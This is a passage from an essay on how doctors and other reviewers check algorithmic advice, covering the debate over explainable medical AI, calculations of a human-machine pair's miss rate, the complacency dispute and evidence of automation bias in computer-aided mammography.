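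Doctors combine a number they cannot check with their own judgement. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical patients and estimates from an existing, validated cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator's estimate the same weight as their own judgement, and conflict between the two did little to reduce the estimate's influence.

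*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) describes a formal version of this approach, which adds the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescales the result. If a doctor puts the risk at 30% and the algorithm puts it at 12%, the combined figure is 21%. Averaging may well be more accurate than trusting either estimate alone, especially if the two go wrong in different ways. But it doesn't check either estimate, so a doctor who always gives them equal weight will move halfway to the algorithm's score whether that score is right or wrong.

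### Is proven accuracy enough?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument that doctors may not need to know how an algorithm works if their hospital can show that it is accurate across hundreds of patients. He pointed out that doctors often don't know why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still can't be sure why lithium stabilises mood.

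Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. An experienced doctor's judgement about a particular patient can be as opaque as an algorithm, and harder to test. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine. If a hospital chooses a less accurate algorithm because people can understand it, some patients will get the wrong diagnosis as a result. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is assurance that other benefits make up for the risk, a phrase Hatherley and colleagues took up in their reply.

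*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes this as a consistency argument, because it holds algorithms to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of unexplained algorithms, but treats London's point as the best objection to its own position. London still wanted regulators to limit each algorithm to the tasks researchers had tested it on, and hospitals to keep auditing it once it was in use.

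I think London's argument succeeds against anyone who would ban all unexplained algorithms.

 

But a doctor isn't expected to check aspirin, whereas she is supposed to judge each diagnosis an algorithm suggests, accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. If tests show that the algorithm is more accurate than she is, and she can't tell when it is wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time. Her approval then adds nothing, although the hospital may be right to use the algorithm.

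### Knowing when to overrule

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that researchers can test whether an algorithm is reliable and fair without explaining it. They argue for explanations because a doctor who disagrees with the algorithm can use them to check its advice. In their example, she favours one treatment and the algorithm recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that his ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the algorithm had made a false association and reject its advice, even though it is right 95% of the time. Knowing only its accuracy would not help her tell the two cases apart.

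Kempt and Nagel, quoted by Lim and colleagues, write that without reasons to examine, a disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, warn that doctors may have to choose between relying on an algorithm completely and disregarding it. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm's. A doctor who always followed that rule would lose any benefit the algorithm offered when the two disagreed.

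Lim and colleagues' argument applies only to explanations that closely match what the algorithm does, and they do not claim that explanations are always worth a loss of accuracy. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations help doctors reject incorrect suggestions.

Another reply to London is that an accuracy figure holds only for the conditions of the test. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred photographs. In clinics, where many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, it worked far less well and became a burden to the nurses who used it. London's requirement that systems be tested in realistic settings would deal with much of this. But conditions also change after a test. Theunissen and Browning point out that many hospitals adopted an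 algorithm for predicting which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate, and that both the virus and the people catching it then changed within months.

One proposal is for developers and hospitals to give doctors an "institutional explanation", an account of what the system is for, how its developers tested it, where it is unreliable and when its next audit is due. A doctor who knows that a skin-cancer system was trained mainly on images of light-skinned people has a reason to doubt its answer for a patient with dark skin, even if she doesn't know how it analyses the image.

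A well-known pneumonia model shows why doctors need to know which outcome a model predicts and under what conditions. The model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia, which struck doctors as absurd. But the prediction matched the records, because hospitals gave asthmatic patients faster and more intensive care. As London pointed out, the model was accurate about deaths under usual care. It would be dangerous only if somebody used it to decide who could do without that care. Theunissen and Browning doubt that a list of the model's most important factors would have cleared up the confusion, since the list would have included asthma but not the extra treatment.

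*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reports another argument against requiring explanations: doctors already use MRI scanners without being able to explain how they work. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a radiologist interprets the scanner's image, whereas a diagnostic algorithm's output is already an interpretation. A better argument in the same article is that the output is only one part of a doctor's assessment, and she can use her judgement about the rest.

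Suppose the patient with a 12% risk of returning to hospital was looked after at home by his wife, who died yesterday. If the doctor knows that the score leaves out home circumstances, she has good reason to think that 12% is too low, even if nobody can explain how the score combines the things it does include. But if she raises the figure because he is old and takes many medicines, she may be counting factors twice. To tell these cases apart, she needs a list of what goes into the score and a description of the patients on whom its developers tested it.

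Doctors do not always have even this much information. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend whose cancer had been treated successfully with gruelling chemotherapy. An algorithm then predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to have it. They could not tell her how the algorithm had been trained, which cancers it handled best, what factors it used or when it had last been evaluated. Without that information, they could not know whether to doubt its prediction for a patient like her.

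## Calculating and measuring what a human check adds

A hospital cannot tell how accurate its doctors will be with an algorithm just from how accurate each is alone, because the combined accuracy also depends on whether the doctors catch the particular errors the algorithm makes. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out how to calculate this for a mammogram reader and her software, treating the two as one system. The same method applies to any tool that flags problems for a person to act on.

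### The miss rate of the pair

A real problem can get past the pair in two ways. Either the machine doesn't flag it and the reviewer overlooks it, or the machine flags it and the reviewer dismisses the flag. Adding the two together gives the miss rate of the whole system:

*system miss rate = (machine's miss rate × conditional miss rate) + (machine's hit rate × reviewer's miss rate on flagged problems)*

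The *hit rate* is another name for the machine's sensitivity. The *conditional miss rate* is the share of the problems the machine missed that the reviewer also misses.

Suppose the machine misses 10% of real problems and a reviewer working alone misses 20%. If their failures were independent, she would overlook 20% of the problems the machine missed. If she also acted on every correct flag, the pair would miss 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.02, or 2%. If she instead overlooked 60% of the problems the machine missed and dismissed 10% of its correct flags, the pair would miss 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.15, or 15%.

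| Out of 1,000 real problems | Independent failures, no correct flag dismissed | 60% conditional miss rate, 10% of correct flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| The machine misses | 100 | 100 |
| The reviewer overlooks, out of those | 20 | 60 |
| The machine flags | 900 | 900 |
| The reviewer dismisses, out of those | 0 | 90 |
| The pair misses | 20 | 150 |

The machine had flagged most of the 150 missed problems. Strigini and colleagues point out that this limits how much better software can help. Even if the machine flagged every problem, the pair would still miss 10% of them, because the reviewer dismisses 10% of correct flags. Halving the machine's misses would reduce the pair's miss rate only from 15% to 12.5%. Halving the share of correct flags that the reviewer dismisses would reduce it to 10.5%.

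A miss rate of 15% is lower than the reviewer's 20% when she works alone, but higher than the 10% the hospital would get by acting on every machine flag without review. Any benefit from having a reviewer must therefore come from the false alarms she rejects. Strigini and colleagues use the same equation for false alarms as for misses.

Suppose the machine examines 10,000 sound cases as well as 100 real problems, and flags 2,000 of the sound ones. The reviewer wrongly accepts 200 of these flags and wrongly raises concerns about 160 unflagged cases. Her review increases the hospital's misses from 10 to 15 and reduces its false alarms from 2,000 to 360. Adding five misses to remove 1,640 false alarms reduces total harm if a miss does less than 328 times as much harm as a false alarm.

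### Why people and machines miss the same things

A reviewer who misses only 20% of problems on her own can have a conditional miss rate of 60%, because some problems are hard for everybody. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 problems are hard and 900 are easy. The machine misses 70 of the hard ones and 30 of the easy ones, for a total of 100. The reviewer, working alone, misses 80 of the hard ones and 120 of the easy ones, for a total of 200.

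The machine missed 100 problems, of which 70 were hard and 30 were easy. The reviewer misses 80% of hard problems and about 13% of easy ones (120 out of 900), so she can be expected to miss 56 of the 70 and 4 of the 30. That makes 60 of the 100, although she has never seen the machine's output. Her failures are independent of the machine's within each group, and the overall dependence comes entirely from mixing hard problems with easy ones.

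Strigini and colleagues express this as a *covariance*, a measure of how far the difficulty of a problem for the machine goes along with its difficulty for the person:

*chance that both miss = machine's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate + covariance*

In the example, the chance that both miss is 6%. If their misses were independent, it would be 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, so the covariance is the remaining 4%. The same pattern appears in mammography. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) found that readers working without the software missed 14% of the cancers it marked and 57% of those it did not mark.

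The machine can also influence the reviewer. Suppose relying on it too much raises her conditional miss rate, on the 100 problems it doesn't flag, from 60% to 75%. The pair then misses 165 of the 1,000 problems instead of 150. That is still fewer than she would miss alone, because the flags help her with the other 900 problems. She dismisses 90 of those, but would have missed 140 without the machine.

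A high conditional miss rate does not prove automation bias. If reviewers who can't see the machine's output also miss 60% of the same cases, the cases are hard. The remedy would then be a machine that fails on different cases, since warning reviewers not to rely on the current one would achieve little.

The covariance can also be negative, if the machine does best on the problems that people find hardest. Spelling checkers do this to some extent, for instance with "innoculation". A less accurate machine may then give better results when paired with a reviewer. Suppose another machine misses 15% of problems instead of 10%, but the reviewer catches 80% of the ones it misses. If she dismisses correct flags at the same rate as before, the pair misses 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.115, or 11.5%, compared with 15% for the pair with the more accurate machine.

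Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues write in *Computer Aided Detection* that a tool would not reduce readers' errors if it gave correct advice only on cases they would get right anyway. They cite a 1985 analysis by Robert Sorkin and David Woods, who concluded that tuning a computer as though it worked alone does not always produce the best results from the computer and its user together.

The mix of cases matters too. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures that they consider realistic in size.

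| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses | 7% | 41% |
| The reader misses, when the software has missed | 18% | 90% |
| The reader misses, when the software has marked the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| The pair misses | 14.3% | 60.5% |

In a trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult, the reader and software together miss 23.5% of all cancers. In a clinic where only 10% are difficult, they miss 18.9%. If the developers cut the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their present number, the clinic's miss rate falls only to 18.7%, even though easy cancers are nine-tenths of the total, because the reader does almost as well on an easy cancer without the software's mark as with it. The same reduction for difficult cancers lowers the miss rate to 17.1%.

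These predictions assume that readers keep behaving as they did before. Strigini and colleagues expect that assumption to hold for small changes to the software, but a large improvement might make readers less attentive.

### When is checking worth the time?

Checking takes time that the reviewer could spend on something else. A check pays for itself when

*cost of checking < chance of an error × chance of finding it × loss if it gets through*

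Suppose checking a suggestion takes one minute and finds 80% of errors, and an error that gets through takes 120 minutes to fix. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × 120 = 4.8 minutes, more than the minute it takes. If 0.5% are wrong, it saves less than half a minute. Checking breaks even when the error rate is 1 ÷ (0.80 × 120), or about 1%. Below that rate, a reviewer who checks every suggestion will still catch some errors, but overall she will spend more time than she saves.

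She may also be able to do a quicker check. Suppose a six-second glance finds 30% of errors. It is worth doing if more than about 0.3% of suggestions are wrong. The full check takes 54 seconds longer and finds another 50% of errors, so the extra time is worth spending only if more than 1.5% of suggestions are wrong. Between 0.3% and 1.5%, the best policy is to glance, though an observer might well call a reviewer who does this careless.

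The calculation is hard to use because the reviewer has to know the error rate. If one suggestion in 200 is wrong, she has more than a one in three chance of seeing no errors in 200 suggestions. She also can't count the errors she fails to find. In breast screening, where cancers are rare and the software misses few of them, Strigini and colleagues think readers may not see enough misses to notice if the software starts missing fewer.

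A reviewer who stops checking also stops learning about the machine. If an update makes it worse, she will keep accepting its suggestions because of its past record. This is a reason to check a few suggestions at random even when errors seem too rare to justify checking just to correct them.

### The dispute over complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the experiment that did most to establish the idea of complacency. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. An automated routine monitored the simulated system for malfunctions but missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch while steering and managing the fuel by hand.

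For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the routine's failures than those whose routine kept changing. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability changed.

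Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent. But every look at the automated task took attention away from steering and fuel, and the experiment did not establish how much checking would have been worthwhile. So although people missed failures, the low detection rate does not show that they should have looked more often.

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued in 2003 that we can't call an operator complacent until we know how often an ideal operator would look and have shown that this one looked less often. Even an ideal operator will miss some failures if he has other work to do, because he can't look everywhere at once. Alberdi and colleagues report that Moray also objected to the word "complacency" because it implies the operator is at fault, when the problem is often the tool's design.

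Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reached a similar position in a 2005 review of research on imperfect diagnostic aids. They argued that operators choose to depend on an aid they know is unreliable to save their attention for other tasks, especially when the workload is high. Their argument fits the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. It explains the difference between constant and changing reliability less completely, because both groups had the same steering and fuel tasks.

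The calculation suggests one reason for that difference. People whose aid keeps changing in reliability repeatedly see that its past record is a poor guide, so they have more reason to check it. But some participants in the constant-reliability group had an aid that was always poor, and they also had plenty of reason to check. The experiment therefore gives some support to both sides.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks in a flight simulation and calculates which way has the lowest. By this measure, in data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

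In this model, the best pattern of monitoring is the same however reliable the automation is, but in the one-minute example a reviewer should check less as the machine improves. Both results can be right for their own tasks, but the difference shows how much the judgement of an operator depends on the costs a researcher assumes.

Some later researchers have adopted Moray's standard, at least in words. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". They developed a scale to measure people's general tendency towards complacency, and they distinguish this tendency from trust. Such a score may help predict who will monitor badly, but somebody still has to work out what good monitoring would be in a particular job.

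*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, keeps the term "complacency" and explains it mainly by how people allocate attention. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that experts show it as well as beginners. Moray could accept both findings. If experienced people look at a reliable system less often because they rarely find a problem when they do, more practice will only reinforce the habit.

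The disagreement matters most for the choice of remedy. If reviewers check less than they should by their own standards, an employer can try training or reminders. If they already use their time well, following reminders would waste it, and the employer would do better to make checking easier, for instance by putting the evidence on the same screen as the suggestion.

### When somebody else bears the loss

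The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer bears the full loss from her own mistakes. In medicine, the patient usually bears most of it. Suppose an undetected error still wastes 120 minutes, but only 12 of them are the reviewer's and the rest are other people's. A one-minute check then saves her time only if more than 1 ÷ (0.80 × 12), or about 10%, of suggestions are wrong. If 5% are wrong, she saves time by not checking, but other people lose far more time than she saves.

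We can therefore accept much of what Moray, Wickens and Dixon say without concluding that people check enough. A doctor with 40 patients to see may be using her time sensibly, given how her employer judges her, and still be checking too little for her patients' good. Calling her complacent blames her attitude, when her employer decided how many patients she would see. An employer who wants checking to serve the patient has to use the patient's loss in the calculation, then give the reviewer enough time to act on the result.

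A reviewer can also have reason to check far more than is useful, if she would be punished for a miss but nobody counts the hours she spends or the sound suggestions she rejects.

### When errors are rare

Rare problems are harder to find, even for people who are looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which volunteers searched for tools among other objects in cluttered images, much as airport screeners search X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when 1% did, they missed 30%.

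Further experiments by Wolfe and others suggested that the volunteers had become more willing to decide that nothing was there, but no worse at telling a tool from other objects. This habit is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally serious, because "nothing there" is the right answer for 99 images out of 100. It is a bad habit when the rare object is a bomb, since missing one is much worse than a false alarm.

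Experts behave similarly. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The readers may have taken more care because they knew the session was a test, but the difference is in the direction expected from the laboratory work.

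This is a problem for anyone who relies on a person to catch a machine's errors, because the better the machine, the rarer its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that Wolfe's figures applied to a reviewer looking for wrong suggestions. If 10% of suggestions were wrong, she would miss 16% of the errors, and 1.6 wrong suggestions in every 100 would get through. If only 1% were wrong, she would miss 30% of the errors, and 0.3 in every 100 would get through. The better machine is still much the better choice. But it makes a tenth as many errors, and about a fifth as many get through, so the reviewer contributes less than her earlier record would suggest.

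It also means that a test with far more errors than ordinary work will overstate how well people catch them on the job. A reviewer who catches 93% of errors in a training exercise where half of the suggestions are wrong may catch a much smaller share in her daily work.

### What an acceptance rate can and can't show

Many systems record how often reviewers accept the machine's suggestions, but this rate alone doesn't show how well they are checking. A high rate could mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking, or that the machine is usually right. Suppose a machine makes 2,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong, and three reviewers each accept 95% of them.

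| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A reviewer who rejects one in 20 at random | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| A reviewer who rejects only right suggestions | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is the same for all three, even though one removes every error and another only does harm. A change in the rate also doesn't mean much by itself. If acceptance rises from 90% to 95% after a few months, the reviewers may have stopped reading, or the developers may have improved the machine.

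The acceptance rate is more useful when the machine's error rate is known from another source, because it can then show that a check is poor. A reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of suggestions she rejects. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and she rejects only 1%, she catches at most a fifth of the errors, and fewer if any of her rejections were mistaken. The acceptance rate still can't show that a check is good, because it doesn't measure whether she rejected the right suggestions.

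An organisation can learn more by having an expert re-examine a random sample of the suggestions that reviewers accepted. This works well when errors are common, but the sample has to be large when they are rare. If the expert finds no errors in 300 accepted suggestions, as many as 1% of all accepted suggestions could still be wrong, at the usual 95% level of confidence. On tasks where even an expert can't recognise the right answer, the sample will reveal only the errors the expert can see.

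### Planting errors

Another method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to report it as she would a real one. The system then notifies her that the object was not real, or that she missed a test image, and records the result. Because supervisors know which bags contained a planted image, they can calculate her miss rate without waiting for real weapons to appear.

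For a clinical or office tool, an organisation can mix wrong suggestions with genuine ones. To measure omission errors, it has to plant cases with a real problem that the machine has not flagged. Alberdi and colleagues proposed something similar for mammography in their 2005 paper, mainly to keep mammogram readers alert. Readers would occasionally see fictitious cases with incorrect marks, often enough to remind them of the kinds of errors the software makes. The organisation also needs a reliable way to remove planted cases afterwards, so that no pharmacist dispenses a planted overdose.

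Counts from planted errors are less precise than they look. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, her catch rate in the test is 60%, but with a different 50 errors she might have caught 26 or 35. The standard deviation due to chance is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, and her true rate could easily be two standard deviations higher or lower. A standard 95% interval for small samples runs from roughly 46% to 72%, so she could be missing anywhere from about 28% to 54% of errors. A colleague who catches 36 out of 50 may be no better than she is.

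The organisation would need about four times as many planted errors to halve the width of that range. If a reviewer handles 100 suggestions a day and one in 200 is a planted error, it takes 100 working days to reach 50 planted errors. Planting one in ten would take only five days, but errors would no longer be rare, and Wolfe's results suggest that the reviewer would catch more of them than usual. Pooling the results of a whole department is easier and can give a reasonably precise average, but it reveals little about any one reviewer.

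The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's own. Suppose 25 of the 50 were obvious and 25 subtle, and the reviewer caught 24 of the obvious ones and six of the subtle ones, which gives the same 60% overall. If 80% of the machine's real errors are subtle, her catch rate at work would be about 38% (0.80 × 24% + 0.20 × 96%). Past errors by the same machine can supply realistic examples, but an organisation knows only about those that somebody noticed, which are likely to be the easier ones to spot.

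The value of a human check depends on how often the reviewer spoils right suggestions as well as how often she catches wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer catches and corrects 60% of wrong suggestions and replaces 1% of right ones with something wrong. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, then in every 1,000 suggestions she corrects 30 errors and introduces between nine and ten. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, she corrects six and still introduces about ten, so her review adds more errors than it removes. A test that plants wrong suggestions therefore also needs some that are known to be right, so that the testers can count how many of those the reviewer spoils.

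## Finding what the machine missed: evidence from mammography

The manufacturers of CAD software gave mammogram readers a procedure meant to keep the software's misses from doing harm. The reader first examines the whole mammogram without the marks and decides whether to recall the woman. The reader then looks at the marks and may add a recall because of them, but may not cancel one. Readers who follow this procedure recall every woman they would have recalled without the software, and perhaps a few more, so CAD can't make them miss a cancer. According to its labelling, the R2 ImageChecker, the tool used in most of the British research, did not increase the potential for missed lesions when used as directed.

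This argument assumes that her first reading is as good as it would be without the software. The procedure can't guarantee that, because she knows she will see the software's marks afterwards.

### Cancers without a mark

In 2004 Paul Taylor and colleagues published a trial in which 50 British readers read 180 sets of mammograms twice, once with the ImageChecker software and once without. On average, using it made no significant difference to the share of cancers they recalled or the share of healthy women they did not recall. But the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

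Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a set of 60 cases in which the software missed many more cancers. Thirty of the cases had cancer. The software had marked the cancer in only ten of these, had put marks only in the wrong places in 11, and had put no marks in the other nine. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set with CAD, and nobody told them that the software would do worse than usual.

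The readers using CAD recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% for CAD users in the original trial. The cancers might have been harder to detect, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same set without CAD.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place: recalled | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place: recalled | 53% | 66% |
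| 9 cancers with no marks: recalled | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers: recalled | 52% | 68% |
| 30 women without cancer: not recalled | 90% | 86% |

The cancers were hard to detect, since readers without CAD also missed nearly a third of them. But readers with CAD did much worse, especially on mammograms the software had left unmarked. None of the 20 readers with CAD recalled either of two women whose mammograms had no marks, whereas six of the 19 readers without CAD recalled one of these women and four recalled the other.

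The researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the results of the first, which used CAD. The CAD group had 12 radiologists and the other group six, so the CAD group appeared, if anything, better qualified. Yet it also did worse on the cancers that the software had marked correctly, where the marks should have helped. That nine-point difference was not statistically significant. If it arose because the CAD group was generally less willing to recall women, the same reluctance could account for about nine points of the 25-point difference on the unmarked cancers, leaving 16. The study is therefore stronger evidence that missing marks did harm than of how much harm they did.

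Six experienced readers later looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. The researchers concluded from these judgements that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

Ten of the readers who had used CAD filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Like writers with a spelling checker, they could see the software's false alarms but not its misses. Four thought that it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial, although it had missed about twice as many. Five said its marks were more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

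Other laboratory results show the opposite. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that in the 2003 experiment on cancers that earlier readers had missed, 17 of the 19 radiologists found more cancers with CAD. All 19 also recalled more women, whereas the British readers with CAD recalled fewer women of every kind than those without it. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect how willing readers were to recall women rather than how well they could tell cancer from healthy tissue.

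### Help for some readers and harm to others

A tool with an average effect of zero may have no effect on anyone, or it may help some people and harm others. To find out which was true here, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the original trial's data on 50 readers and 180 cases. Using the readings made without CAD, they measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's ability by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. A perfect reader would score 1 and someone recalling women at random would score 0. The readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

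CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct recalls in nearly 2,000 readings. It lowered the six strongest readers' recall rate for the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct recalls in 89 readings. The software had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones.

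Six readers is a very small group, and the researchers drew the line between strong and weak after looking at the data. Readers chosen for doing best without CAD were probably also a little lucky, and would tend to do slightly worse on any other reading. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because a reader's ability score was not significantly related to how many cancers she found. They call their analysis exploratory, and it gives stronger evidence that CAD's effect varies between readers than it does for where the dividing line falls.

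*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) reports an earlier analysis of the same trial that looked at individual areas of the images. A researcher entered 2,889 of the readers' paper reports into a database to record which areas each reader had noted. With CAD, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to note a cancerous area that the software had marked correctly, and 4.7 points less likely to note one that it had not. False marks had a larger effect. Readers were 12.3 points more likely to note a healthy area if they could see a mark on it, and 4.9 points more likely to judge it suspicious.

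These results rule out the simplest explanation of the trial's zero average, that readers ignored the marks. They also avoid the main weakness of the 2004 experiment, because the same people read the same images in both conditions, in random order. The 2008 analysis measured ability over both readings, which reduces the problem of lucky readers. It too suggested that CAD made the best 10% to 20% of readers worse on some cancers. Surprisingly, these were cancers of moderate difficulty that the software had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may mostly distract such readers.

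The pattern resembles Galletta's results with the spelling checker, which helped weak writers with the errors it flagged and removed strong writers' advantage on the errors it missed. Without CAD, the six strongest readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the others 29%. A loss of 14.5 points would bring the strongest readers down to about 26%, removing their advantage too. A larger share of people lost out in Galletta's study, where strong writers were half of the sample, than in the mammography study, where the strongest readers were six out of 50.

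A tool with these effects may still be worth having if it helps most readers. But a hospital's best reader, who is most likely to find what the software misses, could become less likely to do so when using it.

### Why an absent mark changes a decision

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) described three ways a tool like CAD can lead a reader to miss a cancer she would have found without it.

She may search less. She stops before she has examined the whole image, and never sees the spot.

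She may treat the software's marks as diagnoses. She sees the spot and decides to recall the woman, but changes her mind when she finds that the software has not marked it. This breaks the rule against dropping a recall, and she could in principle notice herself doing it.

Her threshold for acting on an unmarked spot may also rise. Working alone, she would recall a woman with a moderately suspicious spot to be safe, but with the software she holds back, perhaps to see whether it marks the spot. She has broken no rule, because the rule protects a decision to recall and she never made one. She may not realise that her standard has changed.

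Only some of the possible explanations for all three require too much trust in the software. A reader may search less because she trusts the tool to do part of the job, but she may also search less because the tool takes up her time. An earlier evaluation of ImageChecker found an average of about two marks per case. At that rate, a reader screening 1,000 women, seven of whom have cancer, would have about 2,000 marks to consider, and radiologists tend to want an explanation for each mark before they dismiss it. This work could exhaust even a reader who thinks the software is worthless.

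A reader's threshold for recall can also rise without her trusting the machine. A screening programme can investigate only a limited number of women. If the marks lead a reader to recall some women she would otherwise have passed, she has to recall fewer of the others to keep her total down, and women with doubtful, unmarked spots are an obvious group to pass.

She may also have learned, correctly, that the absence of a mark is informative. Suppose that seven in 1,000 women have cancer, that the software marks 90% of the cancers, and that it leaves only 30% of healthy women's mammograms unmarked. Among women with a mark, about nine in 1,000 have cancer, which is only slightly above the average. Among women with no marks, at most 2.3 in 1,000 do. Because women with no marks are about two-thirds less likely than average to have cancer, she could reasonably give the absence of marks some weight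 without any special trust in the tool.

A reader may even follow software she distrusts when a case is very uncertain and she has nothing else to go on. Some people also make less effort because someone or something else is sharing the task, which psychologists call *social loafing*.

These distinctions affect which remedy will work. Telling readers not to trust the software won't give them more time, and making them record a decision before they see the marks won't help if their threshold has already risen.

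The original trial offers some evidence that readers were reassured when CAD marked nothing. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman when reading without CAD tended to move closer to "no recall" with it. There was no such systematic change for women with cancer. But readers changed about 28% of their decisions between the two readings, so some inconsistency is normal with or without CAD.

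Researchers can now track readers' eyes to test whether they search less. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, gave ten readers from the British screening programme 60 cases to read without software and then, six weeks later, with a modern AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader recalled about ten of these (71%) when working alone and five or six (39%) with the AI.

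When reading the cancers the AI had missed with its help, the readers fixed their gaze slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the researchers attributed the missed lesions to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. But the fixation rate fell by about 6%, while the share of cancers recalled fell by nearly half, so reduced search may be only part of the explanation. The readers also correctly passed more of the healthy women whose images had false marks, 39% instead of 21%. A higher threshold for recall would produce both this increase and the fall in cancers recalled.

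All ten readers did the unaided round first, so any other change in their habits over the six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. They also had little experience of working with AI and might have learned to use it better. They resisted false marks, whereas *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong ratings. The false marks still took up time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more marks, true or false.

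In another eye-tracking experiment, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) calls this a more efficient search. It is more efficient as long as the AI directs radiologists to the right areas, but they are less likely to find a cancer elsewhere.

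### CAD in ordinary clinics

The sets of mammograms used in laboratory studies contain far more cancers, and far more software failures, than radiologists see in a clinic. Two large studies examined routine practice in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

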